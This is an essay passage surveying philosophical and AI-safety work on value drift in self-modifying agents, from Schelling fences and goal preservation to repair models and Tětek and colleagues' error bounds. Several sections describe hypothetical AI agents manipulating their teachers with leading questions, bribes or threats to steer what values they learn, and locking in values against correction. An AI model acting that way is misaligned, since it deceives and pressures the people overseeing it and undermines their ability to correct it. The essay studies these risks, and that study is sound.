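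So foresight solves the problem when the agent's predictions are accurate, but *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* gives some reasons to doubt that they will be. The agent would have to predict how each change will affect the willingness of a later, more intelligent version of itself to make further changes. The effect might appear only ten modifications later. In another of the essay's examples, an AI that studies human well-being gradually gives more weight to brain chemistry and less to purpose and meaning. Its behaviour seems fine until it becomes able to drug the human race into permanent euphoria.

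### Limits fixed in advance

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit before he starts and commit to it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after "Schelling point", which he uses to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

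The park agent would lose little by leaving a generous margin. If it commits to stopping at 0.60, it gives up five payments, worth 1 point in total. By its original values, this is worthwhile if aiming for 0.55 instead carries more than about a 3% chance of sliding all the way to Q.

The limit is hard to enforce. As Alexander notes, the Gandhi at 95% would be eager to use the same method to set a new limit at 90%. An oath will restrain him only if the pills haven't weakened his respect for oaths, and the friend's threat will work only while he still cares about his possessions. The commitment should therefore depend on something the pills don't affect. With value drift, that may be hard to identify, because a change in one of an agent's values can change others.

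Somebody also has to decide where the limit goes. A comment on Armstrong's 2013 post *Mahatma Armstrong* makes fun of this. In it, a person shows a young AI a series of changes that ends badly, as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a small upgrade, and the AI then asks for a general rule to determine which upgrades are safe.

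A limit on an agent's changes can fall anywhere safely before the first bad step, if stopping early sacrifices little. But this assumes that the agent can measure what is changing, as it can with w, and knows roughly where the danger begins. A limit on the changes an agent chooses also won't prevent accidental ones.

### Whether later gladness justifies a choice

A change may need a limit even when the agent can predict that it will be happy with the result. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines reasoning from such predictions in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). The reasoning looks good when she concludes that she should work on her paper tonight instead of going to a movie because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. But a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could argue in the same way that she will love the child and be glad she had it, and Harman thinks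 the girl should wait.

Harman argues that the mother's love does not cloud her judgement. The mother may fully understand that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so the same preference would not yet be reasonable.

Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth doesn't change when the believer does. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people come to love different people and become different themselves.

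One of Harman's examples is close to self-modification. Someone who likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being lazy considers joining the Army Reserves. They know that the army would make them tougher and more respectful, and that they would then value these traits. Harman denies that this gives them a reason to join. The girl's case also shows that predicted gladness can support both options, since if she waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. Choosing whatever would make one gladdest doesn't help either. A mother who can barely manage with four children would be intensely glad to have had a fifth, but only mildly glad to have prudently stopped at four.

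Harman still thinks her reasoning about the paper is good, because working on it really is the better choice and that is why she will be glad she did. The same kind of reasoning goes wrong if the later gladness would be unreasonable, as with a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices, or would rest on misleading evidence. It also goes wrong if the gladness would come from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last is a particular danger for an agent that rewrites its own values.

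Harman's counterexamples depend heavily on love for particular people, and one could accept them while keeping the principle for other cases. She replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe the restricted version. She seems right about the burden of proof, though her reply doesn't show that later approval is never informative. She also leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was right and turned out for the best. If they could, regret would not be a reliable sign of error either.

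### Steering what one learns

An agent that is supposed to learn its values from people may have a motive to manipulate the teaching. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, and illustrates it with an agent that is 50% sure it ought to bake people cakes and 50% sure it ought to kill them. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before acting.

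If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its mixed values. If it does ask, it expects to hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and to act on the answer. If it judges these results by its present values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and it won't ask. This is a design error, because the agent is using its present values to judge what it will do after it has learned better. If it judged each result by the values it would have after hearing the answer, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

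Unfortunately, the corrected agent still has a reason to manipulate the lesson if it can predict the answer.

| Situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| It expects "cake", and can make one cake or cause three deaths | 1 | 1.5 |
| It expects "cake", and can make three cakes or cause one death | 3 | 1.5 |

In the first situation the agent avoids the question, but in the second it would make sacrifices to hear the answer. Armstrong notes that a capable agent could get the answers it wants by choosing whom to ask, asking them when they are tired, using leading questions, offering bribes, or making threats. It would then have answers from real people to support its values, and those values need not make it regret how it got the answers.

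To remove the incentive, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

expected later probability that u is correct, given a = present probability that u is correct

The agent may learn that cake is right, but it can't choose an action that makes it expect that answer. The condition must also hold given any fact. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't know whether cake or death is easier may avoid hearing that the moral option is the hard one, since hearing this would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

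Armstrong's alternative is an agent that doesn't care whether its values change. When it switches from one utility function to another, it adds a constant to its score to make up the expected difference. The park agent expects 84 points if it stays at 0.8, and 65 by its new scores if it moves to 0.5, so the move would come with a bonus of 19, and the agent gains nothing by resisting or encouraging it. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts entirely on its old values before the switch and entirely on its new ones afterwards. But it may have no motive to look after the mechanism that updates its values, and it will sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now. It also depends on its teachers to choose the right values, since it won't object if they choose the wrong ones.

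### Asking a judge who has not changed

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. The nobleman is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. His ideals later fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

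Parfit supposes that age hasn't clouded the husband's judgement. If it had, his wife could ignore him, as one might ignore a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he earlier asked one to withhold. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from their promises to him, so she can refuse only if she thinks she made the promise to someone else. Parfit suggests that this could make sense if a person's identity over time consists of connections of memory, character and intention, and so comes in degrees. When the connections are weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, who no longer exists and so can't release her.

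The wife still has the standard that her husband has lost, whatever we think about identity. An AI might do something similar by keeping an unchanged copy of itself and consulting it about every change. A copy of the park agent with w at 0.8 would report that the move to 0.5 loses 3.4 points a year, even if the altered agent saw nothing wrong. The copy would also help with gradual change, because it would compare each new version with the original instead of the previous one.

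The altered agent still needs a reason to act on what the copy tells it. The nobleman knew what his younger self would have said and wanted the land anyway, but his wife's veto stopped him. A copy would also need a veto, or would have to report to someone who had one.

The copy also lacks everything the agent has learned since the copy was made. It may object because it has different values, or only because it doesn't know that the wetland has dried out. Teaching it the same facts might expose it to the same influences that changed the agent. The copy's approval also doesn't show that the agent's values are good, since a copy of a machine that has always wanted paperclips will approve of wanting paperclips.

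A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital entry suggests instead building systems that defer to human judgements, including those people would reach on reflection, so that designers don't have to get every setting right at the start. A reply objects that this may only move the problem into the system's model of people. The system might summarise human judgements with a rule that works well in training but fails in some extreme case, such as Pascal's mugging. The commenter doesn't think Pascal's mugging would come up in the kind of system they have in mind, and the two don't resolve the disagreement.

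Relying on agents that have already changed would be riskier. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rationally rely on what others tell her about it. She discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they reason from being glad that their children exist. The objection seems stronger when the witness is an altered copy of the agent, since the alteration may have directly produced the copy's approval.

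### Whether earlier values deserve to win

A critic may say that all of this favours earlier values merely because they are earlier. Reversing Parfit's story supports this objection. A young nobleman despises the peasants and fears that he will soften towards them, so he signs a document to keep the land from them and makes his wife promise never to revoke it. Later he becomes a socialist. The document then prevents a change that many readers would welcome, and the argument that an altered judge can't be trusted would apply equally to him.

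The charge succeeds against anyone who treats the earlier self's disapproval as proof of error. Neither self's approval of its own values proves much. The park agent was just as satisfied with its weight when it was 0.8 as it is now at 0.5.

To prefer the earlier weight, we need a reason that has nothing to do with which came first. There may well be one. If the trustees set w at 0.8 after years of studying the park, and a software fault moved it to 0.5, then the first weight came from a process that took account of wildlife and visitors, and the second came from one that didn't. The same reason would favour the later weight if 0.8 had been a programmer's careless guess and the trustees had corrected it. (Whether a change of values can be legitimate without any such correction is a separate question.)

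This reason requires somebody to judge which processes are good. The agent could keep a log of how it acquired each of its values, but it would judge the log by its present standards. Baker's agent, which regards its own drift as correct moral reasoning, might approve of every entry.

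## The case that a change of values need not be an error

A third view holds that an artificial agent could give up a final value without making a mistake, whereas the two views so far treat such a loss as something to prevent or undo. People often give up things they once wanted for their own sake, and we don't usually call that a mistake. Defenders of the third view have two independent arguments. The first is that an agent breaks no rule of rationality by dropping a goal. The second is that some changes of values are improvements, even if the earlier self would have resisted them.

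### Dropping a goal without failing at it

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make the argument about rationality in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they reject the usual argument for goal preservation. That argument is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that we can expect a superintelligent AI to pursue certain instrumental goals whatever its final goals are.

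Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Someone who wants to catch a train, knows that it leaves in ten minutes and stays on the sofa is means-irrational. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays may be ends-irrational, even if he plans perfectly. Defenders of the convergence thesis want it to cover agents with almost any final goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. They can't argue that a machine should go on wanting paperclips because paperclips are worth wanting.

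Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. There seems to be no time at which she had a goal and failed to take a means it required, because she had already dropped the goal when she was offered the cake. This is the timing problem, and it applies to any agent that drops or changes a goal.

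Southan and his co-authors claim only that an agent that abandoned its goals would not be means-irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

Many philosophers already think that giving up an end can be one way to be rational about it. On the "wide-scope" reading, rationality requires this whole conditional to be true of you: if you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend the means. You can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a difficulty for this reading. Suppose you have an end that you think you can achieve only by killing a rival, and you can change neither the end nor the belief. You can then comply only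 by intending the killing, so it seems to follow that you ought to intend it.

A self-modifying agent can escape this difficulty because it can change its ends, but this ability also causes trouble for the repair argument. After the fault that lowers w but leaves the trustees' rule intact, the park agent can bring its values and its rule back into line by either restoring the weight or deleting the rule. Deleting the rule would remove the regret while leaving w lowered, and if the timing problem is sound, that would not be means-irrational either.

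### When the failure takes place

An obvious reply is that Ronya makes her error on Monday, when she still has the goal and does something that will prevent her from fulfilling it. This reply relies on the usual argument for goal preservation, in which an agent judges a change by the goal it still has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, allows that a paperclip machine could change its goal after reflecting on it, but thinks this would rarely or never happen outside special strategic situations. In one such situation, a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead.

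Southan and colleagues call the reply about Monday the delay objection. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue. If she throws away her brush on the first evening, she will have a goal on the second day that she can't achieve. But they make an exception for cases where the agent will lack the goal itself. If Marian no longer wants a blue wall by the second day, she will have no such goal to fail at.

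Critics answer that someone is means-irrational when she fails to take a means she knows to be necessary, whether or not she achieves the goal. Marian would be irrational to throw away her brush even if a neighbour then happened to paint the wall for her. Keeping the goal is normally a necessary means too. If Marian knows on the first day that she will lose the goal unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake that day.

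The critics seem right about Marian if her goal is for the wall to be blue, since she can see that it will stay unpainted whether she loses the brush or the goal. Southan and his co-authors also discuss the "goal-first objection", which counts failures relative to the goal rather than the agent. By that count, Ronya fails once on Tuesday. They reply that she fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal". An agent may have other reasons to protect a goal, such as believing that without it, it would do something morally wrong or be worse off. But the convergence thesis is meant to hold even if there are no moral truths and the AI has no well-being, so its defenders can't rely on these reasons.

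The disagreement is largely about what it is to have a goal. Gandhi refuses the pill because his objection to murder covers the murders he would commit after changing his mind. A stamp collector may collect for its own sake and still see no reason to make sure that she will be collecting in ten years. Both have final goals, but only Gandhi's gives him a reason to keep it. The timing problem is therefore convincing for goals like the stamp collector's but not for goals like Gandhi's.

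### Two ways of scoring the future

In online discussion of the paper, one reply puts the difference into formulas. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, Vₜ the values it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent maximises the expected value of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

and another kind maximises the expected value of

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Everitt and colleagues call these the realistic and hedonistic agents. The realistic agent protects its values. It will also want any agents it creates to have similar values, as the LessWrong entry *preference stability* points out. The hedonistic agent would like to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy.

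Ronya is neither of these. Southan and his co-authors claim only that she doesn't fail at any goal she has, not that she gains anything by dropping her goal. We can represent her with a third formula, which isn't theirs. At each time, the agent's shortfall is the best score it could have achieved by the values it has at that time, minus the score it did achieve. The agent tries to keep the total of these shortfalls as low as possible.

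The table applies this to the park agent, with w starting at 0.8 and the same discount as before. The last column instead measures the shortfall by the agent's original values.

| Next year's utility function | Shortfall by the values held each year | Shortfall by the original values |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| w = 0.5 | 0 | 30.6 |
| 10 for every outcome | 0 | 15.3 |

The middle column gives the agent no reason to prefer any of the three, so it won't seek out a change, but it has no reason to resist one either. If a sponsor offered it 0.01 points this year to move to 0.5, it would accept, because refusing would be a shortfall by its current values.

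The timing problem doesn't affect agents of the first kind, because they keep their values as a result of how they choose, whether or not changing them would be irrational. The paper also doesn't show that such agents are unlikely. Its critics expect us to build them, since people are roughly like this, some current AI systems seem to be too, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. Southan's side can reply that this is a different argument with a narrower conclusion, since Omohundro and Bostrom meant their claim to cover almost any superintelligence, including one quite unlike people or present systems.

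Some critics suspect that the argument works only for an agent that looks one step ahead. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can take either of two actions, each of which produces ten. The second action also changes its goal to making cakes. The machine may choose either action if it counts only those ten paperclips, but if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it will avoid the second, unless it would have made no more anyway. Southan and his co-authors would deny that foresight is the issue, since Ronya can foresee that she will decline the cake. But an agent that foresees the loss of paperclips and cares about it now will not be indifferent between the two actions.

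Even if agents care about the future, it doesn't follow that they will protect their values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad is writing about power, but the same distinction applies to protecting values. The park agent could do more for wildlife by locking in the weight it gives to wildlife, but it may choose not to if it also cares about being open to the trustees' corrections.

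### Why any value should stay fixed

In *Let Values Drift*, Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, questions the wish to keep one's values. He is responding to a worry among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, that they will stop caring about this later in life. Worley replies that they care about it because of the conditions of their lives, and that if those conditions change, their values may as well change too. He doubts that people have values the way they have possessions. On his account, people value things from moment to moment, and "a value" is a pattern we pick out afterwards. He suspects that people who fear drift are attached to what they value now and afraid of impermanence.

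One critic objects that this reasoning applies to every value, including the wish not to cause needless suffering, because all our values have causes that might have gone differently. If that were enough to make a value not worth protecting, no value would be. The critic compares values to the winner of a race, who doesn't agonise over worlds in which someone else won. Worley answers that he is not telling anyone what they should value, but then he gives a person who wants to protect their values no reason to stop.

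Another critic thinks he fails to distinguish between different kinds of change. Someone who changes their mind because of a good moral argument may be getting closer to what they would value after full reflection. There is no reason to expect this if a cosmic ray alters their brain, or if an attacker hacks an AI's program. On this view, only the second kind of change is drift, and people who worry about drift don't object to the first.

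Worley would probably treat regret as one more thing an agent values at a particular time under particular conditions. If the park agent now wants its old weight back, it can restore it. If it stops wanting this before it makes the repair, nothing has gone wrong. This position is consistent, but it leaves out the agent's belief that the wildlife matters. An agent that regrets losing its concern for wildlife has this belief, and it will not be reassured to hear that its regret may pass.

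### Changes that look like improvements

An agent that tries to make its values consistent may conclude that one of them was mistaken. Suppose the park agent holds that every animal counts equally wherever it lives, but also gives double weight to animals near the visitor centre. It finds that many of its other values depend on counting animals equally and that none supports the double weight, so it removes the double weight. It now thinks it was wrong to have this value, and it reached that judgement using only values it already held. Its earlier self might well have agreed if someone had pointed out the conflict.

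This change plausibly corrects an error rather than being one. However, consistency alone doesn't determine which value should go. The agent could also have become consistent by giving up equal counting and revising everything that depended on it. It kept the value with more support from its other values, which is sensible if most of them are sound. But if most of them came from the same fault, making them consistent may remove the last sound one.

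In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet have. In one example, a student takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. For now it bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. But she would be disappointed if chocolate or a good grade was all she got from the class. Callard thinks that the student is acting on a value she grasps only in part, and that the student knows this. If the class succeeds, she will understand better what she was after.

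As discussed earlier, Harman showed that someone can't justify a choice merely by predicting that they will be glad of it. Callard's student has a better justification, because she already sees some value in the music and can test this by listening to more of it. But a recruit to a cult can aspire too, and he may treat each doubt as a sign of how much he still has to learn. Callard's account explains how a person can rationally work towards a new final value, but it isn't enough to show that the value is good.

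If the student later regretted having learned to love music, Callard would have reason to take the regret seriously, since the later self better understands what the student was aiming at. Callard could not defend the park agent's fall to 0.5 in the same way, because a software fault caused it and the agent was not trying to learn anything or to acquire the lower weight.

### Whether only instrumental values change

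A common reply to all such cases is that the final values have stayed the same. On this view, the values we would endorse on reflection as final are exactly those we would never want to change. When our preferences about how to organise society change, as they should, those preferences were instrumental. A deeper value stays fixed and governs how the others should be revised. The music student, then, always wanted to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating, and has only discovered that this includes symphonies.

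The reply is correct about some cases, such as a park agent whose w was only ever an estimate of what the trustees want. It is also correct about the agent that drops the double weight, provided the agent already cared about having values that agree with each other.

But this reply can be made about any series of changes, because we can always invent a constant value that they all served, such as "want whatever this process leads you to want". We could attribute that value even to someone whom a cosmic ray turns from a pacifist into a murderer. The reply has content only if there is evidence that the agent had the deeper value before the change and that this value favoured the change. In Bostrom's example of the person who decides to have a child, we know of no such value, and the person may have had ordinary reasons for wanting a child. Even people who make this reply tend to admit that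 actual humans aren't coherent enough to have final values that never change.

In practice, an agent that believes its deepest values are already settled has reason to lock them in. If it has identified them wrongly, locking them in will prevent it from discovering the mistake.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann, who has written a series of essays on AI and changes in human values, takes this danger seriously. She judges whether a change is legitimate by how it comes about. Very roughly, a change is legitimate when the person helps determine it and remains able to correct its course, as with an aspiration like the music student's. It is illegitimate when something bypasses or weakens this ability, as manipulation does.

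Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change can itself be a harm. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing aspirations would restrict their freedom, even if it left them content with the values they had. She supports this with John Stuart Mill's argument that, because people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, we should act on our best present understanding but protect our ability to change our minds. She also thinks that anyone designing a society without knowing their place in it would want this protection for everyone.

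People can lose the ability by writing their values down too precisely. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how people come to care about a measure instead of what it was meant to capture. A school that grades its students will pay attention to whatever raises grades, and may stop noticing wisdom or curiosity. Nobody can state their values perfectly at the first attempt, so people depend on noticing what they left out, which is harder once they have a written statement. A powerful AI system that optimised for the written version would make it harder still. Ammann's example is a system that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria. A human reader might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should have been looking for something else, but the system won't.

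This counts against Omohundro's precaution of having an agent write out its goals explicitly. Suppose the park agent writes "wildlife" down as the number of birds. It can check its values against the record every day and find no drift, but it will never discover that it should have been counting frogs. Ammann doesn't oppose writing values down, since numbers make it possible to compare and combine information from different places, but she wants people to be aware of this drawback.

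If we extend Ammann's test from people to machines, it gives clear answers about the park agent. The drop in w was illegitimate because a fault caused it and the agent played no part. That holds even if the fault also erased the rule about the trustees, so that the agent regrets nothing. But an agent might revise its weight carefully, able to stop at any point, and later regret the change. Ammann could call that change legitimate but unfortunate. Regret may still be useful to her as a sign that the agent can correct its course.

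### Giving each self a share

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how someone should make decisions when their values have changed or will change, perhaps because of the decision itself. He proposes that they use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves, so that no single self's values settle the decision. People may differ in how much weight they give each self.

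For a park agent that has moved from 0.8 to 0.5, let α be the weight that it gives to its earlier self, with the rest going to its present self. The plans score

P: 8.4α + 6.0(1 − α)

Q: 5.0α + 6.5(1 − α)

The agent should choose P whenever α is more than about 0.13. A small share for the earlier self is enough because it would lose 3.4 points a year under Q, while the present self would lose only 0.5 under P.

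This depends on whether a point is worth the same to both selves. If each of the present self's points is worth ten of the earlier self's, then α has to be about 0.6 before P wins. The agent's choices at either time don't reveal the right conversion rate, because multiplying all of a utility function's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks the options. Pettigrew recognises that his method requires such comparisons between selves, and he has to argue that they are possible.

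On this approach, an agent whose weight has changed from 0.8 to 0.5 may keep the new weight and still choose P out of consideration for its earlier self. The change is not an error that it must either undo or accept. The agent doesn't need to regret the change, so Pettigrew offers a kind of partial repair in cases where the repair argument does not apply. However, a fault could remove the agent's practice of giving past selves a share. The averaging also does not depend on how each self got its values, so a self that resulted from a cosmic ray gets its share like any other, unless the agent has some further reason to reduce it.

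### Whether the process can be the test

Following Ammann, we might ask how the change came about rather than which self approves of it. This helps when the two selves disagree about wildlife but agree about evidence, because both can accept that a careful review by the trustees is a better guide than a software fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correct weight is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5, and that the trustees' review, which picks the correct weight 80% of the time, chose 0.8. If a fault then moves the agent to 0.5, the chance that 0.5 is correct is 20%, because the fault gives no information about which weight is correct. If an independent second review of the same quality moves it to 0.5 instead, the chance is 50%. If the second review is 90% reliable, the chance is about 69%. These figures don't depend on whether either self likes its own values or regrets the change.

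But the calculation assumes there is a correct weight and that somebody knows how reliable the reviews are. If there is no correct weight, a good process can still make a change legitimate in Ammann's sense. But two good processes might then lead to different weights, and neither would be an error. Examining the process also reveals more about the change than about the values. A fault could, by luck, move an agent from a bad weight to a good one. The change would be illegitimate because of its process, but undoing it would make things worse.

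An agent also can't choose a fair process by setting all its values aside. As Armstrong observes, an agent with no motivations would have no motive to do anything, including learn. So its present values influence whatever process it goes through, and they may give it a motive to steer the result, as in the cake and death example. An agent that wants to keep a low weight on wildlife could arrange a review that meets every formal requirement but is still likely to give the answer it wants.

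The process test can therefore replace a judgment by the earlier or later self's values only if both selves accept the same standard for a good process and the agent didn't rig the process in advance. Both selves are more likely to accept the same standard if the agent agrees on it with other people before its values change and leaves a copy with them. The standard would then survive a fault that erased it from the agent. Someone would still have to revise it occasionally, because it could be mistaken too.

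## Whether repair can keep pace with accumulating change

An agent that can repair its values will still lose them if they change faster than it repairs them. So far, the case for repair has dealt with one change at a time. A fault lowers the park agent's w, and the agent notices and restores the old number. A system that keeps rewriting itself might go through thousands of changes, and it would sometimes make mistakes in both choosing and repairing them. People who trust repair and people who fear drift disagree about whether such a system would correct its mistakes faster than it made them.

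### An agent that chooses almost perfectly

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent's later policies do as well as its first one, but only if the first is exactly optimal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that fall slightly short of optimal. It uses the same model, in which γ discounts each later step and the agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total.

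An agent is an ε-optimiser in a given situation if

value of its choice ≥ value of the best choice − ε

Both values include the whole discounted future, along with any self-modifications that the choice leads to. Suppose that an agent is an ε-optimiser at the start. Tětek and colleagues prove that the policy it has reached by step t can be worse than its original policy, on average over what it might have observed, by at most

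min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

Because γ is less than 1, the first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second. At that point, the agent may be losing everything it can lose.

A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t − 1) × δ when the agent evaluates it from step 1. The agent's loss evaluated from step 1 is at most ε, so the largest possible δ is ε/γ^(t − 1).

With γ at 0.9, the park agent loses 34 points if it chooses Q forever instead of P, counted from the year it starts. Suppose the agent's margin of error, ε, is 0.1, and it sets up a chain of successors. Each one chooses P and hands over to the next until year 57, when that year's successor and all later ones choose Q. Discounted to year 1, the loss is 34 × 0.9^56, or about 0.09 points, which is within the margin of error. The table gives the largest loss that the bound allows in this example.

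| Year | Largest loss, counted from that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 17.5 |
| 57 | 34 (all it can lose) |

Tětek and colleagues construct a similar chain to show that the bound can't be improved much. Their agent chooses between an action that scores 1 and one that scores 0. It takes the first up to a certain step and the second from then on, and its loss comes within a factor of γ of the bound.

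The park agent has lost almost nothing by its own discounted measure, but the loss matters to anyone who has to live with the agent in year 57. Tětek and colleagues think it will probably matter to designers, who may have added the discount only to make planning manageable and still care about the distant future. A heavier discount allows a faster decline. The bound grows by about 11% a year when γ is 0.9 and by about 1% when γ is 0.99.

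### Why mistaken premises do not compound

Tětek and colleagues also study agents that choose perfectly but start from slightly wrong premises. One has a utility function that is off by up to ε, another makes inaccurate predictions, and a third discounts the future too heavily. None of them gets worse with time.

The agent with the wrong utility function can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because at each step it may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Suppose the designers wanted w at 0.8 but the park agent starts at 0.75. It scores P at 8.0 instead of 8.4 and Q at 5.25 instead of 5.0. Its scores are off by at most 0.4, so it can lose at most 2 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9), or 8 points, and this limit is the same in year 50 as in year 1. If P and Q are the only plans, it loses nothing, because it still chooses P. An agent with inaccurate predictions can lose at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1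 − γ(1 − ε)). If the probabilities it assigns to its next observation are never off by more than one percentage point, it can lose at most about 1.65 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9.

Goal preservation explains the difference. An agent that chooses perfectly by its own premises won't adopt a policy that is worse by those premises, so its initial mistake neither grows nor gets corrected. The agent at 0.75, for example, has no more reason to move to 0.8 than to 0.7. This protection against growth disappears if the agent makes any errors in choosing. An agent with every kind of fault can lose up to the sum of the separate bounds, and one term of that sum grows exponentially.

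### What the bound assumes

Tětek and colleagues make the same assumptions about self-modification as Everitt and colleagues, and also assume that the agent runs forever and that no human can correct it. They look for the worst case and don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. An agent whose errors were random and mostly small might behave quite differently. Knowing that it makes errors wouldn't necessarily help the agent, because it would be just as liable to err when thinking about them.

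Tětek and colleagues contrast self-modifying agents with agents that don't modify themselves, and say the latter don't deteriorate. This depends on assuming that the latter choose within ε of the best in every situation, not just the first. Without that assumption, an agent that never changed its own program could also be an ε-optimiser at the start, choose P for 56 years and then switch to Q, because an ordinary policy can take account of the date.

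If a self-modifying agent met that standard in every situation, it wouldn't deteriorate either. In year 56 the park agent would have to refuse to hand over to a successor that chooses Q, because the handover would lose 30.6 points and the agent's margin is 0.1. So the theorem shows that an agent can't rely on having been nearly perfect when it started, and has to regain its accuracy after each change. It doesn't show that repair must fail.

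### What the repair aims at

A simple model shows how much depends on the target of the repair. Suppose each modification moves the park agent's w another 0.02 below its original value, and the agent then removes a tenth of its distance from the original. If the distance was D before the modification, then after the repair it is

0.9 × (D + 0.02)

The drift is 0.018 after the first round and 0.034 after the second, and it levels off at 0.18. At that point each modification raises it to 0.20, and each repair removes a tenth of that, bringing it back to 0.18. The agent's w never falls below 0.6, so the agent keeps choosing P however many times it modifies itself.

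Suppose instead that each repair moves the agent back toward the last version it approved. The repair removes a tenth of the latest 0.02, and the agent approves the result, which becomes the new target. Each modification therefore leaves 0.018 of drift that no later repair will remove. The agent switches to Q after the fifteenth modification. After 50 modifications the drift is 0.9, which is more than wildlife's entire original weight. This agent modifies itself as often as the other one and removes the same fraction of what it counts as error, but like Gandhi with his pills, it compares each version only with the one before.

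If each modification adds drift s and each repair removes a share r of the agent's distance from its original values, that distance has a ceiling of s × (1 − r)/r. When s is 0.02, the park agent stays with plan P as long as r is above about 7%.

The drift has a ceiling only because the repair gets stronger as the values move further away. If the agent could never remove more than 0.015 at a time, at least 0.005 of each change would remain, and the agent would switch to Q by the fifty-third modification. This model seems at least as plausible as the first, because a badly damaged agent may have less capacity left to repair itself.

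### Whether drift has a direction

So far every change has pushed the same way. One argument for expecting changes to be mostly for the worse is that most possible values are bad, so a change that isn't aimed at keeping the good ones will probably lead away from them.

The argument is right that random change leads away from a specific state, though this isn't obvious with a single weight w, since a random change is as likely to raise w as to lower it. An agent with a hundred separate weights could change in many directions, and very few of them lead straight back to where it started. Most random changes would move it sideways, which takes it further from its original weights.

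Random changes to an agent's values add up slowly. After 50 random steps of 0.02, the agent would typically be about 0.14 from its original values, and it would take about 2,000 steps to reach 0.9. If it also removed a tenth of that distance after each step, it would settle at about 0.04. An agent with good values can also aim to keep them, so its changes needn't be random, and it can stay near those values even if they are a small fraction of the possible ones.

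The argument is therefore strongest for undirected changes. For a system that repairs itself, constant pressure in one direction is more dangerous than random damage, as when a sponsor pays the park agent for each reduction in w.

### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes to slow drift with a metagoal, which is a goal about how the agent's other goals may change. Let G(t) be the agent's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal is to modify itself only in such a way that

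d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

where c is less than 1. In other words, each change in the goals must be smaller than the one before it by a fixed factor.

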